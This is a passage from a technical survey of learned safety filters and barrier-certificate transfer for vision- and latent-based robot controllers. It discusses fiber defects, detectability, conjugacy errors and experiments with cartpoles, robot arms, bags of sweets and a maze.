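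Readings outside the set may not fully explain the failures. If 8.8% of readings fall outside it, many of the 33 recovered runs probably contained some too. The steering method also made a difference. One method accounted for nine of the 12 failures and another for three, while the third recovered in all 15 of its unsafe scenarios. The recoveries are good evidence that the correction helps in fog and rain, but the theorem doesn't explain them, because the learned set did not meet the theorem's main premise.

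### When one image fits several states

Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement determines the state. A single camera frame breaks this assumption for the car, because it does not show the car's speed.

The filter's safety proof still holds without the assumption that similar images come from similar states, because it uses only the bound ε. The assumption matters when engineers derive ε from data, since averaging the states of similar training images works only if those states are similar. In a corridor with identical doors every 4 m, two positions 4 m apart can produce the same image. Whatever position the module reports for that image, it is wrong by at least 2 m at one of them, and more training images will not change this.

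An error caused by missing information is harmless if that information does not affect the action. A robot in the corridor may need to know its distance from the walls, which the image shows, but not the number of the nearest door. A contract can allow for this by accepting either position. Speed, however, does affect the braking needed. At a gap of 30 m, the car can stop from 20 m/s but not from 25 m/s. The risk score in the driving study has no term for speed, so two states with the same gap can have the same score and need different braking.

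The module can estimate speed from several frames, but the error bound grows. If each estimate of the gap can be off by 2 m in either direction, the speed calculated from two estimates a tenth of a second apart can be off by 40 m/s. To get within 1 m/s, the car would have to compare estimates 4 seconds apart, and it would travel 80 m in that time. The bound of 1 m/s used above therefore requires a wheel sensor, or evidence that the error changes slowly from frame to frame.

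VISION-SLS can be used when a single image does not determine the state. In the learned matrices C for the parked-car scene, the quadrotor and the TurtleBot, every velocity column is zero, so the short vector y contains no direct information about speed. The controller uses the whole history of readings and the equations of motion, and the tube includes the uncertainty that remains. This handles missing speeds if the equations are accurate, but it cannot determine which door a robot in the corridor started beside, because both starting points produce the same sequence of images.

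## When a proof about learned visual features holds for the real system

Many newer controllers do not use the explicit state estimates of the previous section. An encoder E compresses each observation to a latent z, a second network f_z predicts the next latent from z and the action, and the barrier function φ takes the latent as input. This may be the only choice for the open bag from the first section, because nobody can list its state variables. A latent also has far fewer entries than an image, which makes a certificate easier to verify.

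A proof about φ shows that the learned model's latents stay in the region φ ≥ 0. It doesn't prove that the real system stays safe, because the model can predict the wrong latent and the encoder can discard information that matters for safety.

Suppose an encoder outputs the gap to the stopped vehicle but not the car's speed. A car 30 m away at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop, so h = 5 m. At 24 m/s it needs 36 m, so h = −6 m and it will crash. Both states have the latent z = 30, so any function of z has the same value for both. The set of all states that share a latent is called its fiber. The fiber over z = 30 includes states with every speed the car could have at that gap, but only those with speeds up to about 21.9 m/s are safe.

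### From latents back to states

Lutkus and colleagues give conditions under which a guarantee carries over from the latent model to the machine. Take a controller π that picks its action from the latent. From a state x, there are two ways to get the next latent. The machine can move and the encoder can compress the new state, or the encoder can compress x and the model can predict what follows. The forward conjugacy error γ is the largest distance between the two results over a region of states:

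‖E(f(x, π(E(x)))) − f_z(E(x), π(E(x)))‖ ≤ γ.

E takes the state directly here. With a camera, E(x) would stand for the encoder's output on the image taken in state x.

The backward conjugacy error compares states instead. It is the largest distance between the machine's real next state and the state a decoder reconstructs from the predicted latent. The theorems work with either error, so engineers have a choice of training losses.

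The gap-only encoder has a large forward error. If the car's top speed is 25 m/s and it holds its speed for a tenth of a second, the gap shrinks by anything from 0 to 2.5 m. A model given only the gap can do no better than predict a decrease of 1.25 m, so γ is at least 1.25 m.

To see what this error costs, let L be the most that φ can change per unit of distance between latents. If φ satisfies the barrier inequality on the latent model, the real next latent is at most γ from the predicted one, so

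φ(next) ≥ α φ(now) − Lγ.

If m = Lγ/(1 − α) and φ starts at or above −m, its next value is at least −αm − (1 − α)m = −m, so φ never falls below −m. For the gap-only encoder with L = 1 and α = 0.9, m is at least 12.5 metres. An α close to 1, which made the car brake early and gently, increases this slack. With α = 0, the slack would be only 1.25 metres.

L and γ are meaningful only as a product. Halving all the latents halves γ and doubles L, so a small model error alone is little evidence of safety. In continuous time, where φ may fall by at most c·φ per second, the slack is Lγ/c.

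The slack keeps φ above a known level, but the engineer still has to connect φ with the unsafe states. Lutkus and colleagues do this with an induced latent safe set, which contains only latents that no unsafe state maps to. If the region φ ≥ −m lies inside this set, every machine that starts in the region stays safe.

The condition is strict enough to exclude some safe states. For the gap-only encoder, the set contains only gaps of at least 39.1 m, the stopping distance from 25 m/s. A car travelling at 2 m/s, 10 m behind the other vehicle, is safe, but its latent is outside the set because a fast car could have the same latent.

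Lyapunov functions carry over in a similar way. The inequality becomes V(next) ≤ βV(now) + Lγ, the "almost" condition from the section on checking certificates, so V settles at or below Lγ/(1 − β). *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) uses a related method to transfer certificates between two systems, with a function that bounds the mismatch between their outputs.

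### Two case studies without images

Lutkus and colleagues applied the Lyapunov theorem to a simulated cartpole. A network compressed its four state variables (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed) to two latents. They trained the network on short runs with random forces and found that penalising errors over several steps was critical to a low error over one step. They then designed a linear controller on the latents and trained a Lyapunov function for it.

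Lutkus and colleagues estimated L = 25.60, γ = 0.0183 and β = 0.85. From any start with V ≤ 6.71, V should therefore settle at or below about 3.1. When they measured the effect of the model error on V directly instead of multiplying two worst cases, this bound fell to 1.93. In simulation, the cartpole settled below both bounds and converged from a larger set of starts than the bounds cover. They say that this is not a rigorous verification, because they estimated the constants and regions from grids and simulated runs.

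A small V shows only that the latent is near its goal value. Compressing the cartpole's four state variables into two latent variables leaves a surface of states that share the goal latent, and the theorem allows the cartpole to be anywhere on it. In simulation it still went to the goal state, which the theory does not explain.

The barrier example had two vehicles, one controlled and one driving at constant velocity, with six state variables between them. Lutkus and colleagues chose by hand an encoder that keeps the vehicles' relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. The vehicles had to stay at least 4.5 units apart, and φ was their distance minus 5, so L = 1. An unmodelled disturbance could push the controlled vehicle by up to 1 unit per second, which gives γ = 1. With c = 2 per second, the slack is 0.5, and φ ≥ −0.5 means a distance of at least 4.5 units.

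In the simulation, the vehicles kept that distance even though the disturbance always pushed them toward each other. This example has a proper proof, but it doesn't cover the hard case, where the encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same features. That can't happen here because safety depends only on the relative position, which the encoder preserves.

Neither study used images. Both encoders received the exact state, and Lutkus and colleagues leave control from visual observations to future work.

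### A perfect model and an unsafe machine

Dropping the car's speed at least showed up as a large model error, because speed affects the next gap. Mootz, Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which the missing information leaves no trace. With simple values for its constants, the system has a visible coordinate x₁ and a hidden coordinate x₂:

dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = x₂, h = 1 − x₁ − x₂.

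The encoder keeps only x₁, so z = x₁. The latent model dz/dt = u is exact, so γ = 0. The latent barrier φ = 1 − z satisfies the barrier inequality for any rate c.

Two runs start at x₁ = 0 with a controller that does nothing. In one, the hidden coordinate starts at 0 and stays there. In the other, it starts at 0.1 and grows as 0.1eᵗ, so h = 1 − 0.1eᵗ.

| Time (s) | Latent z | φ | h, hidden start 0 | h, hidden start 0.1 |
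|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −13.84 |

The second run becomes unsafe after ln 10 ≈ 2.3 s. No other choice of φ would certify safety, because the single number φ(0) would have to be at most h at every reachable state with z = 0, and h has no lower bound over those states.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, because the theorem's premise fails here. Every fiber contains unsafe states, so the induced latent safe set is empty. But an engineer who measured only γ would see a perfect score and miss the problem.

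A run-time monitor whose inputs are all the latents and actions up to the present cannot detect the failure either, however it processes them and however much memory it has. The two runs give it identical inputs, so its output is identical too. If it raises an alarm at 2 s in the unsafe run, it also raises one at 2 s in the run that stays safe forever. Comparing predicted latents with real ones, a common way to detect trouble, gives a difference of zero in both runs.

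The backward error would reveal the problem, because the real state moves along x₂ at a speed that grows without limit, while the latent model implies no such motion. But calculating that error requires the true state, which the monitor does not have. The only solution is to give the monitor information about x₂, either by using a different encoder that keeps x₂ if the image shows it, or by adding another sensor if it does not.

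In the example, the latents contain no information about x₂, x₂ grows by itself, and h falls without limit as x₂ grows. If h were 1 − x₁ − tanh(x₂), x₂ could lower h by at most 1, because tanh never exceeds 1. The barrier φ = −z would then be a valid but conservative certificate.

### The fiber defect

When h can fall only so far along a fiber, the designer can put a number on the loss. Mootz and colleagues pick one reachable reference state x_z on each fiber and define the fiber defect as

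D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over all reachable states x on the fiber.

If the reference state for the 30 m fiber has a speed of 20 m/s and the car can also reach that fiber at 24 m/s, the defect is 5 − (−6) = 11 m. States safer than the reference do not count toward the defect. D is the largest defect over all reachable fibers.

Three facts then give a bound on true safety in continuous time. The definition of D gives h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D. The designer calibrates the barrier so that φ(z) ≤ h(x_z) on every reachable fiber. And if φ starts at or above −Lγ/c, it stays there, by the argument of Lutkus and colleagues. Chaining these gives

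h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D ≥ φ(z) − D ≥ −(Lγ/c + D).

L is the steepest slope of φ, γ is the forward conjugacy error, and c is the rate in the barrier inequality. Mootz and colleagues write α instead of c, so in their notation the bound is −(Lγ/α + D).

The bound is negative, so it does not yet guarantee safety. Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall in metres, with L = 0.5, γ = 0.4, c = 4 and D = 0.1. The theorem then guarantees only that h never falls below −0.15, which would allow the robot to end up 15 cm inside the wall.

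The remedy is to enforce the shifted barrier φ − 0.15. If φ − 0.15 satisfies the barrier inequality, the model error can push it no lower than −0.05. Then φ is at least 0.1, so h is at least 0.1 − D = 0.

The designer has to check the inequality again after the shift, because the shifted version is harder to satisfy. At φ = 0.15, the original inequality allows φ to fall by up to 0.6 per second, whereas the shifted one doesn't allow it to fall at all. The machine may not be strong enough to keep φ from falling. If φ is below 0.15 everywhere, the shift also leaves nothing to certify.

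### Detectability

Whether D is finite depends on how the hidden part of the state evolves on its own. A system is detectable from its latents if every part of its motion that does not show up in the latents dies away on its own. A tanker's cameras do not show the liquid sloshing in the tank, but the sloshing settles after each turn, and its force on the truck is limited. A fire inside the tank is also invisible to the cameras, but it grows, so a system that includes the fire is not detectable.

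Mootz and colleagues quantify this. If the hidden coordinates start within r₀ of zero, differences between them shrink at a rate of at least a, and the visible part of the system drives them at a speed of at most κ, then they stay within r₀ + κ/a of zero. Two states on one fiber are therefore at most 2(r₀ + κ/a) apart, and this distance times the steepest slope of h along the fiber is an upper bound on D. With r₀ = 0.1, κ = 0.2 and a = 2, the hidden coordinates differ by at most 0.4.

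Detectability keeps the defect finite, but the defect can still be large. Mootz and colleagues give a version of their example in which the hidden coordinate decays at rate a while the visible coordinate, fixed at 0.5, keeps feeding it. The hidden coordinate settles at 0.5/a, and each unit of it lowers the true safety value h by 0.5. The latent barrier stays at 0.5 throughout. With a = 0.8, h never falls below 0.1. With a = 0.5, the worst case is zero, and with a = 0.25 it is −0.5, although the hidden coordinate is stable in all three cases.

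For linear systems in which h is a linear function of the state plus a constant, Mootz and colleagues prove a nearly exact criterion. If h does not depend on any hidden direction that grows, D is finite and every calibrated barrier carries over with a finite margin. Otherwise, no continuous certificate exists. A designer can check this criterion using the equations of motion, the encoder and h before training any controller. The proof assumes that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that no hidden motion is exactly on the border between growth and decay.

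*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) proposes estimating from data how much a latent reveals about safety. Such an estimate can show that something is missing, but it cannot establish detectability, which matters here because it depends on whether the missing quantity will fade or grow.

Memory can help when a hidden quantity influences later latents. For example, two successive gaps reveal the car's speed. In the small system above, adding k·x₂ to dx₁/dt would make x₂ recoverable as (dz/dt − u)/k. If k is 0.01, this formula multiplies any error in dz/dt by 100. Mootz and colleagues leave open how the difficulty of recovery grows as k approaches zero.

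### What the cartpole experiments found

Mootz and colleagues then took a simulated cartpole whose cart must stay within 2 m of the centre of its track, so h = 1 − |p|/2 for a cart at position p. They started with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. Without friction, the pole's motion depends only on these two numbers and the applied force, so a model can predict the latent exactly without knowing where the cart is.

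In two simulated runs, the pole started with a tilt of 0.1 radians. One cart started at rest in the centre, and the other started at 1.5 m, moving outwards at 0.5 m/s. The latents and actions were identical in both runs throughout. The first cart left the track after 9.0 s, and the second left at the opposite end after 1.8 s. The controller was balancing the pole, but its latent contained no information about the track having an end.

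The next experiment used learned encoders that compressed the four state variables to two latents. As in the case studies above, the encoders received the state and no images. A plain version learned to predict the motion of its latents and to imitate an expert controller. Another version added a loss that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latents by a linear formula. The team trained 30 encoders of each kind on the same data.

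The plain encoders and those trained with the safety loss imitated the expert equally well. Model error did not show which kind was better for certification, since it averaged 0.96 for the plain encoders and 1.29 for those with the safety loss, with widely overlapping ranges. The estimated fiber defect separated the two kinds completely, with a median of 0.803 for the plain encoders and 0.032 for those with the safety loss. Since h is never more than 1 on this track, a defect of 0.8 uses up most of the available margin.

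Mootz and colleagues checked whether any of the track remained after subtracting the whole estimated margin, Lγ/c + D. With c = 4, some of the track remained for 29 of the 30 encoders with the safety loss and for none of the 29 plain encoders they could evaluate. The remaining plain encoder had let the cart leave the track, and its latent barrier was still 0.26 when that happened.

The count depends heavily on c. With c = 1, only 3 of the 30 encoders trained with the safety loss had any states left. This is because the model-error part of the margin, which averages about 0.35 at c = 4, is four times as large at c = 1 and exceeds the highest possible value of h. The plain encoders had no states left at any value of c from 1 to 8.

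These counts measure how much the theorem could certify. They are a poor measure of how safely the controllers drove, since 59 of the 60 kept the cart on the track in every test. Mootz and colleagues estimated the margins from samples and did not build a safety filter, meaning a controller that enforces the shifted barrier.

### Worst-case constants

The theorems depend on the largest model error anywhere in the region, but sampling gives only a lower bound on that error. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter in a simulation of a quadrotor carrying a load on a rod through a gate. A network compressed the system's 16 state variables to eight latents, again without images, and three barrier functions covered vertical clearance, sideways clearance and load swing.

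The controller built by Wu and colleagues allows for model error up to the 99.5th percentile of samples. For vertical clearance, this allowance is 0.36. The largest model error in 547 steps near the gate was 2.46, which requires an allowance of about 2.69 after multiplying by L, so the allowance is 2.33 too small. The allowances for the other two barriers are too small by 1.48 and 0.67. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not achieve a certified transfer. They attribute most of the gap to extreme swings of the load, which the linear latent model predicts badly.

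The quadrotor still passed the gate without a collision in all five test scenarios, compared with one of five for a controller that ignored errors in the measured state. The improvement came from evaluating each barrier over all the latents that such errors could produce. Mootz and colleagues point out that this does not address what the encoder discards, since a better sensor reduces the measurement error but does not change the fibers.

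### Calibration and the reachable set

Calibration requires φ(z) ≤ h(x_z) on every reachable fiber. For the cartpole, Mootz and colleagues lowered each barrier by the smallest constant that made φ ≤ h at every state in their data. The condition may still fail at states outside the data. Checking it also requires the true state and a formula for h. Both are easy to get in a simulated cartpole, but for the open bag there is only a record of which attempts ended in a spill.

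The reachable set is harder to handle because D depends on which states can occur. If the controller always slows the car to 20 m/s before the gap shrinks to 30 m, no faster state on that fiber is reachable, and the fiber's defect is zero. But that is close to what the safety proof was supposed to establish. An engineer can avoid this circular reasoning by assuming that every speed up to 25 m/s is possible. This assumption is sound, but it raises the defect on this fiber from zero to about 14 m.

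After shifting the barrier, the engineer has to estimate D and γ again, because the shifted barrier leads to different actions, which change the reachable set and the model error. If the machine has several modes, each mode's controller has its own γ, and the reachable set has to include the states that any permitted order of modes can produce.

A camera enlarges the set further, because these theorems treat the latent as a function of the state, so the state would have to include the surroundings e. If a cloud dims the picture while the car stands still, the latent changes in a way the model didn't predict, and that change counts towards γ.

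### What an encoder trained on images keeps

Much depends on whether ordinary training makes the encoder keep the right information. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) study this question in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, for world models that predict the next latent without reconstructing the image. Their theory covers linear systems, xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, with latents z = Fx. They assume that a controller with full access to the state could stabilise the system and that observations over time determine the state.

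A controller that receives only the latents can then stabilise the system if and only if no direction v satisfies

Av = λv, |λ| ≥ 1 and Fv = 0.

Such a v is a pattern of motion that does not shrink and that the encoder maps to zero, so this is the detectability condition again.

The usual training does not prevent the encoder from discarding the unstable part of the state. One term of the loss penalises errors in the predicted latent, and another keeps the latents spread out so that the encoder cannot map every image to the same point. If the stable part of the state moves independently of the unstable part, an encoder that keeps only the stable part can minimise both terms, because it can predict that part perfectly and rescale it to have the required spread.

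Toso and colleagues add a network trained to reconstruct the actions taken during a short run from the latents at its beginning and end. For linear systems, they prove that if the reconstruction is exact and the training actions are varied enough, the encoder keeps every direction that the actions can reach within that run.

The test used a simulated cartpole and an encoder that received camera images and direct motion measurements. A linear controller designed on the latents balanced the pole in all ten trials with action reconstruction and in none of ten without it. Planners that searched over action sequences in the learned model succeeded in at least nine of ten trials with either encoder, so the encoder without action reconstruction had evidently kept some information about the unstable motion. The linear controller failed with that encoder because the learned model was inaccurate near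 the balance point.

Action reconstruction helps the latent keep information about what the robot can move, but a robot also has to avoid things that its actions do not affect. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trained a world model with an action reconstruction loss on camera images of a ball in a maze. They then compared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block, where the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. The block was visible in the images, but a filter that used the world model's latent gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair.

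## Safety filters trained on learned visual features

The maze experiment showed that a filter on a world model's latent can miss a block that is clearly visible in the image. But engineers have little else to build on for a task like picking up the open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced the latent safety filter for such tasks in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They learn every part of it from data: the model of motion, the definition of failure, the value function and the backup behaviour. Neither this filter nor its successors come with a proof that the real machine stays safe, so the evidence for them comes from experiments and, for some, a statistical bound.

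### Building the filter

The first step is to train a world model on images and actions. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs of a robot arm with two colour cameras and a bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 runs. In the other 300, an operator picked up the bag, spilling Skittles in half of them. DINOv2, the pretrained network also used in VISION-SLS, encoded the images as latents. A second network learned to predict the next latent from the last three latents and actions.

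People then labelled the images in which sweets had visibly spilled. A small network ℓ learned from these labels to output positive values for the latents of safe images and negative values for those of failures. The labels don't show when a spill became unavoidable, which may be well before any sweet is on the table.

To find that moment, the third step solves the reachability equation from the first section with latents in place of states:

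V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over u of V(f_z(z, u)) }.

If V(z) is negative, the world model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. The latent has too many entries to compute V on a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues use reinforcement learning. One network estimates V while another learns the backup action, which keeps V as high as possible. Both learn from short runs inside the world model, so training them doesn't require the real robot to spill more sweets.

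To make sure that the equation has a single solution that repeated updates approach, they add a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over u of V(f_z(z, u)) }.

The discount gives distant failures less weight. If ℓ is 1 on safe latents and −1 on failures, and the robot is n steps from a failure it can no longer avoid or delay, the equation gives V = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.995, V is negative only if the failure is at most 138 steps away, or about nine seconds at 15 steps a second. That is enough warning for a bag of sweets but may be too little for a pan that overheats slowly.

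At run time, the filter predicts the latent that the proposed action would lead to and evaluates V there. If V is above a threshold ε, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the backup action. The threshold could be 0 if V were exact, but on the arm it was 0.3 to leave room for errors.

### What the first filter achieved

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that moves at a fixed speed and must avoid a round obstacle, because the exact value function is known for this problem. The filter received a colour image and the car's heading. It wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. From 250 starting states where the exact controller can avoid the obstacle, the image-based backup avoided it in 240 cases, compared with 246 for a backup trained on the true state. Using images therefore reduced performance only slightly, but even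 in this simple problem the backup failed from ten states, whereas a safety proof would rule out any failures.

When the world model's training data contained no right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if the only escape was to the right. The missing data made this filter too cautious. Missing data can also make a filter not cautious enough, because a world model trained on data without spills cannot predict one.

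For the arm, the team deliberately trained a bad controller that lifts the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. This is a clear improvement, but with so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be from about 8% to 55%. The filter did not interfere with a well-trained controller. It failed to prevent spills from M&M's bags, which are stiffer than the Skittles bags in the training data.

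Nakamura and colleagues say their implementation lacks formal assurances because the world model, the failure classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

### Switching or correcting

A switching filter can choose only between the proposal and the backup. Since the backup is trained to avoid failure and nothing else, it may simply leave the bag on the table. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura and colleagues measured how much this matters. An arm tried to lift a bag of Skittles from three starting arrangements, 20 times each, under a controller trained on both good and bad grasps:

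| Filter | Spilled | Bag not lifted | Lifted without a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smooth correction, ordinary failure classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but the share of successful lifts stayed at 38%. LatentCBF, the method that paper introduced, raised that share to 80%.

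LatentCBF uses the smallest-change filter from the first section, with V as the barrier function. An exact, undiscounted V qualifies, because V(z) is never more than the best V one step later, so some action always keeps V from falling. Let Q(z, u) be the learned estimate of V after action u, and let u_b be the backup action. The filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_prop‖ subject to Q(z, u) − ε ≥ α (Q(z, u_b) − ε).

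The third row of the table shows that smooth correction alone is not enough. In the braking car example, suppose ℓ is 1 if the car has not crashed and −1 if it has. The exact V is then 1 wherever the car can still stop in time and −1 everywhere else. As the car cruises towards the stopped vehicle, its real margin shrinks, but V stays at 1 and every step satisfies the inequality. The filter intervenes only when one more step would take V to −1, so it behaves like the α = 0 filter whatever α the designer chose.

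This V is still a valid barrier function, but it is flat on either side of the boundary, so the filter treats a slightly risky action the same as a very safe one. A small error in the learned position of the boundary can also make the filter intervene too late. If ℓ is the gap d instead, V is d − v²/(2a), and α works as intended.

Nakamura and colleagues prove a related bound. Let L_ℓ and L_V be the steepest slopes of ℓ and V, and let L_f be the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states under the same action. For two nearby states, the discounted equation allows two cases. Either the difference in V is at most L_ℓ times their distance, or L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_f L_V. Rearranging the second case gives

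L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }, provided that γL_f < 1.

The upper bound shows only that a smooth ℓ is sufficient for a smooth V, although the paper presents it as proof that a smooth ℓ is necessary. The car example shows how a steep ℓ can produce a steep V. The condition is also demanding. With γ = 0.995, the distance between two states must not grow by more than about 0.5% in one step, and contact between a gripper and a bag can easily make it grow more. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold for a world model.

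The first remedy uses the same safe and failed labels but changes how ℓ is trained. At points on straight lines between safe and failed latents, the training loss penalises any difference between the slope of ℓ and a small target value. In a simulated car task, this reduced the largest change in ℓ within one step from 1.2 to 0.17, and the classifier remained about as accurate.

The second remedy in LatentCBF is to take half of the runs used to train Q from the task controller. Earlier filters learned mainly from the backup's actions, so their estimates were poor for the actions a task controller proposes, such as dragging the bag along the table. In a separate test on the arm, a version trained without this mixture moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

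The filter searches for an action by sampling because the optimisation problem is nonconvex. It can score 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds, since Q gives the value of an action directly. Running the world model on each candidate took 115 milliseconds for only 30 candidates. If no sample satisfies the inequality, the robot carries out the backup action.

Most of the remaining failures to lift the bag came from the starting arrangement in which the controller mixed good and bad grasps. LatentCBF succeeded in only 40% of those runs, partly because its corrections sometimes took the controller into situations it had not been trained on. By the 3/N rule, no spills in 60 runs means that the spill rate for these arrangements and this bag is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) takes mixed training further for a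 robot hand by collecting its training data with the filter running.

### A constraint given as an image

These filters have to be retrained whenever the definition of failure changes. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the user supply a new constraint at run time as an image. For a robot that sweeps chocolates across a table, the image might show chocolates in an area that must stay clear.

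Their margin measures how much the present scene differs from that image:

ℓ(z; z_c) = −sim(P(z), P(z_c)).

Here z_c is the latent of the constraint image and sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. P is a small network trained on labelled object positions so that scenes with objects in similar places get similar vectors. A scene counts as a failure if ℓ is at or below a threshold δ. During training, the program picks random images from the world model's data and treats each as a constraint, so a single value function V(z; z_c) learns to handle many constraints.

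Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold δ by conformal prediction, using pairs of images labelled as similar enough to count as a failure. On the arm, δ should catch a new pair of this kind with a probability of at least 90%. But this guarantee covers only the comparison between two images. At run time the filter compares δ with V, a learned prediction about the future, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that the errors in V are small.

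In a simulated car task with 50 different constraint images, the learned backup kept the car safe for 92.4% of the starting states from which safety was possible, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained for one fixed constraint. The learned backup's figure fell to 50.4% in a version where V received only the vectors from P. P keeps the car's position but drops its heading, so V could not distinguish a car driving towards the obstacle from one driving away from it.

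On the real table, the team compared *AnySafe* with three fixed filters, each trained for a different area. When the constraint image showed a place between two of those areas, only *AnySafe* detected the danger as the chocolates approached. The method works only with constraint images from the world model's training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends the approach to constraints expressed in words.

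### What the camera could not show

A filter can also fail because the camera did not record the relevant information. In one experiment in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A filter with a colour camera and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it lifted the pan in only 3 of 20.

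The researchers estimated that colour images remove 22% of the uncertainty about the safety label and infrared images remove 80%. Classification accuracy differed much less, at 87% and 97%, because most of the images were safe and a classifier can score well by labelling nearly every image safe.

The colour-only filter did intervene, but its backup usually left the pan on the hotplate. A simulated version of the task helps explain why. In colour images, a vehicle in a hot region looked burnt only after it had left. The filter learned to keep the vehicle in the region, where it overheated without looking burnt.

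The researchers then trained another world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera at run time. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it could not measure the temperature, so it intervened earlier than the filter with both cameras and at much more variable temperatures.

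In the second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Camera images showed a spill only once it happened. The colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the actions that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once in 50 runs.

Here the researchers left the model unchanged and adjusted the filter's threshold. They used 50 recorded spills and conformal prediction to limit the chance of accepting a spill to about 12%. To meet this limit, the colour-only filter had to reject any action with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could allow up to 24%. With a full bottle, each filter allowed spills in 7 of 50 runs, which is close to the target. But the colour-only filter refused far more harmless actions. With an empty bottle, it allowed pouring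 in only 18% of runs, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

### How many safe actions a latent costs

Mootz and colleagues measure this conservatism for a given latent in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They record many actions and call an action a hazard if it leads to a failure or to a state from which the backup cannot prevent one. They then group similar pairs of latent and action into cells. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

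Suppose 100 safe actions fall into three cells. The first has 40 safe actions and no hazards, the second has 35 and one hazard, and the third has 25 and ten hazards. The overlap is 60% because 60 of the safe actions share a cell with at least one hazard. The single hazard in the second cell is enough to count all 35 safe actions there.

Suppose a filter makes one decision per cell, and cell j contains aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards. To accept no recorded hazard, the filter must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, including all the safe actions in those cells. The overlap is the sum of aⱼ over those cells divided by the total number of safe actions. It is the smallest fraction of safe actions that such a filter can refuse, and a filter that refuses only those cells achieves it.

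The overlap depends on the size of the cells. It is 100% when a single cell covers everything and zero when the cells are so small that each contains one action. Overlap is therefore useful for comparing latents at the same resolution, but it means little on its own.

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in the maze from the previous section, where a planner pushes the ball towards a goal. In the first, the filter uses the planner's own latent, which was trained without safety labels. In the second, the safety labels also help train the world model, and the filter uses the resulting latent instead of the planner's. The third adds a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. All three receive the same camera images and the ball's position and speed. The overlaps below use 100 groups of latents and nine groups of actions.

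| Latent used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Trained jointly with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the safety encoder, wall contacts fell to 6% and block contacts to 1%. The filters on the other two latents had even fewer wall contacts, largely because they often stopped the ball before it got far.

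The refusal rates in the table are well below the overlaps because each filter uses a trained classifier that can separate safe actions from hazards within a cell, instead of making one decision per cell. The theorem therefore sets no minimum for these refusal rates. The classifier also causes some refusals. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same type of classifier the full true state, it still refused 26% of safe actions, more than with the safety encoder. The comparison of goals is not exact either, because the safety encoder's filter used a different classifier in those runs. Still, the large difference in overlap agrees with the results on paired scenes, where the safety encoder's filter gave the right answer for both scenes in 86% of pairs and the filter using the planner's latent did so in none. These results come from one maze and one world model.

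### A one-step guarantee over a whole run

Mootz and colleagues used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold so that the probability of accepting a new hazard is at most 2%. In tests, all three filters accepted close to 2% of hazards. The guarantee is an average over all hazards, so it holds for any latent, even one that contains no information about the block. The filter on the planner's latent could therefore meet the 2% limit while accepting 15% of the hazards caused by the block.

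They then prove a bound for one step. If the ball is in a state from which braking can prevent a collision, braking keeps it in such a state. It can therefore leave these states only if the filter accepts a hazard, which has a probability of at most 2%.

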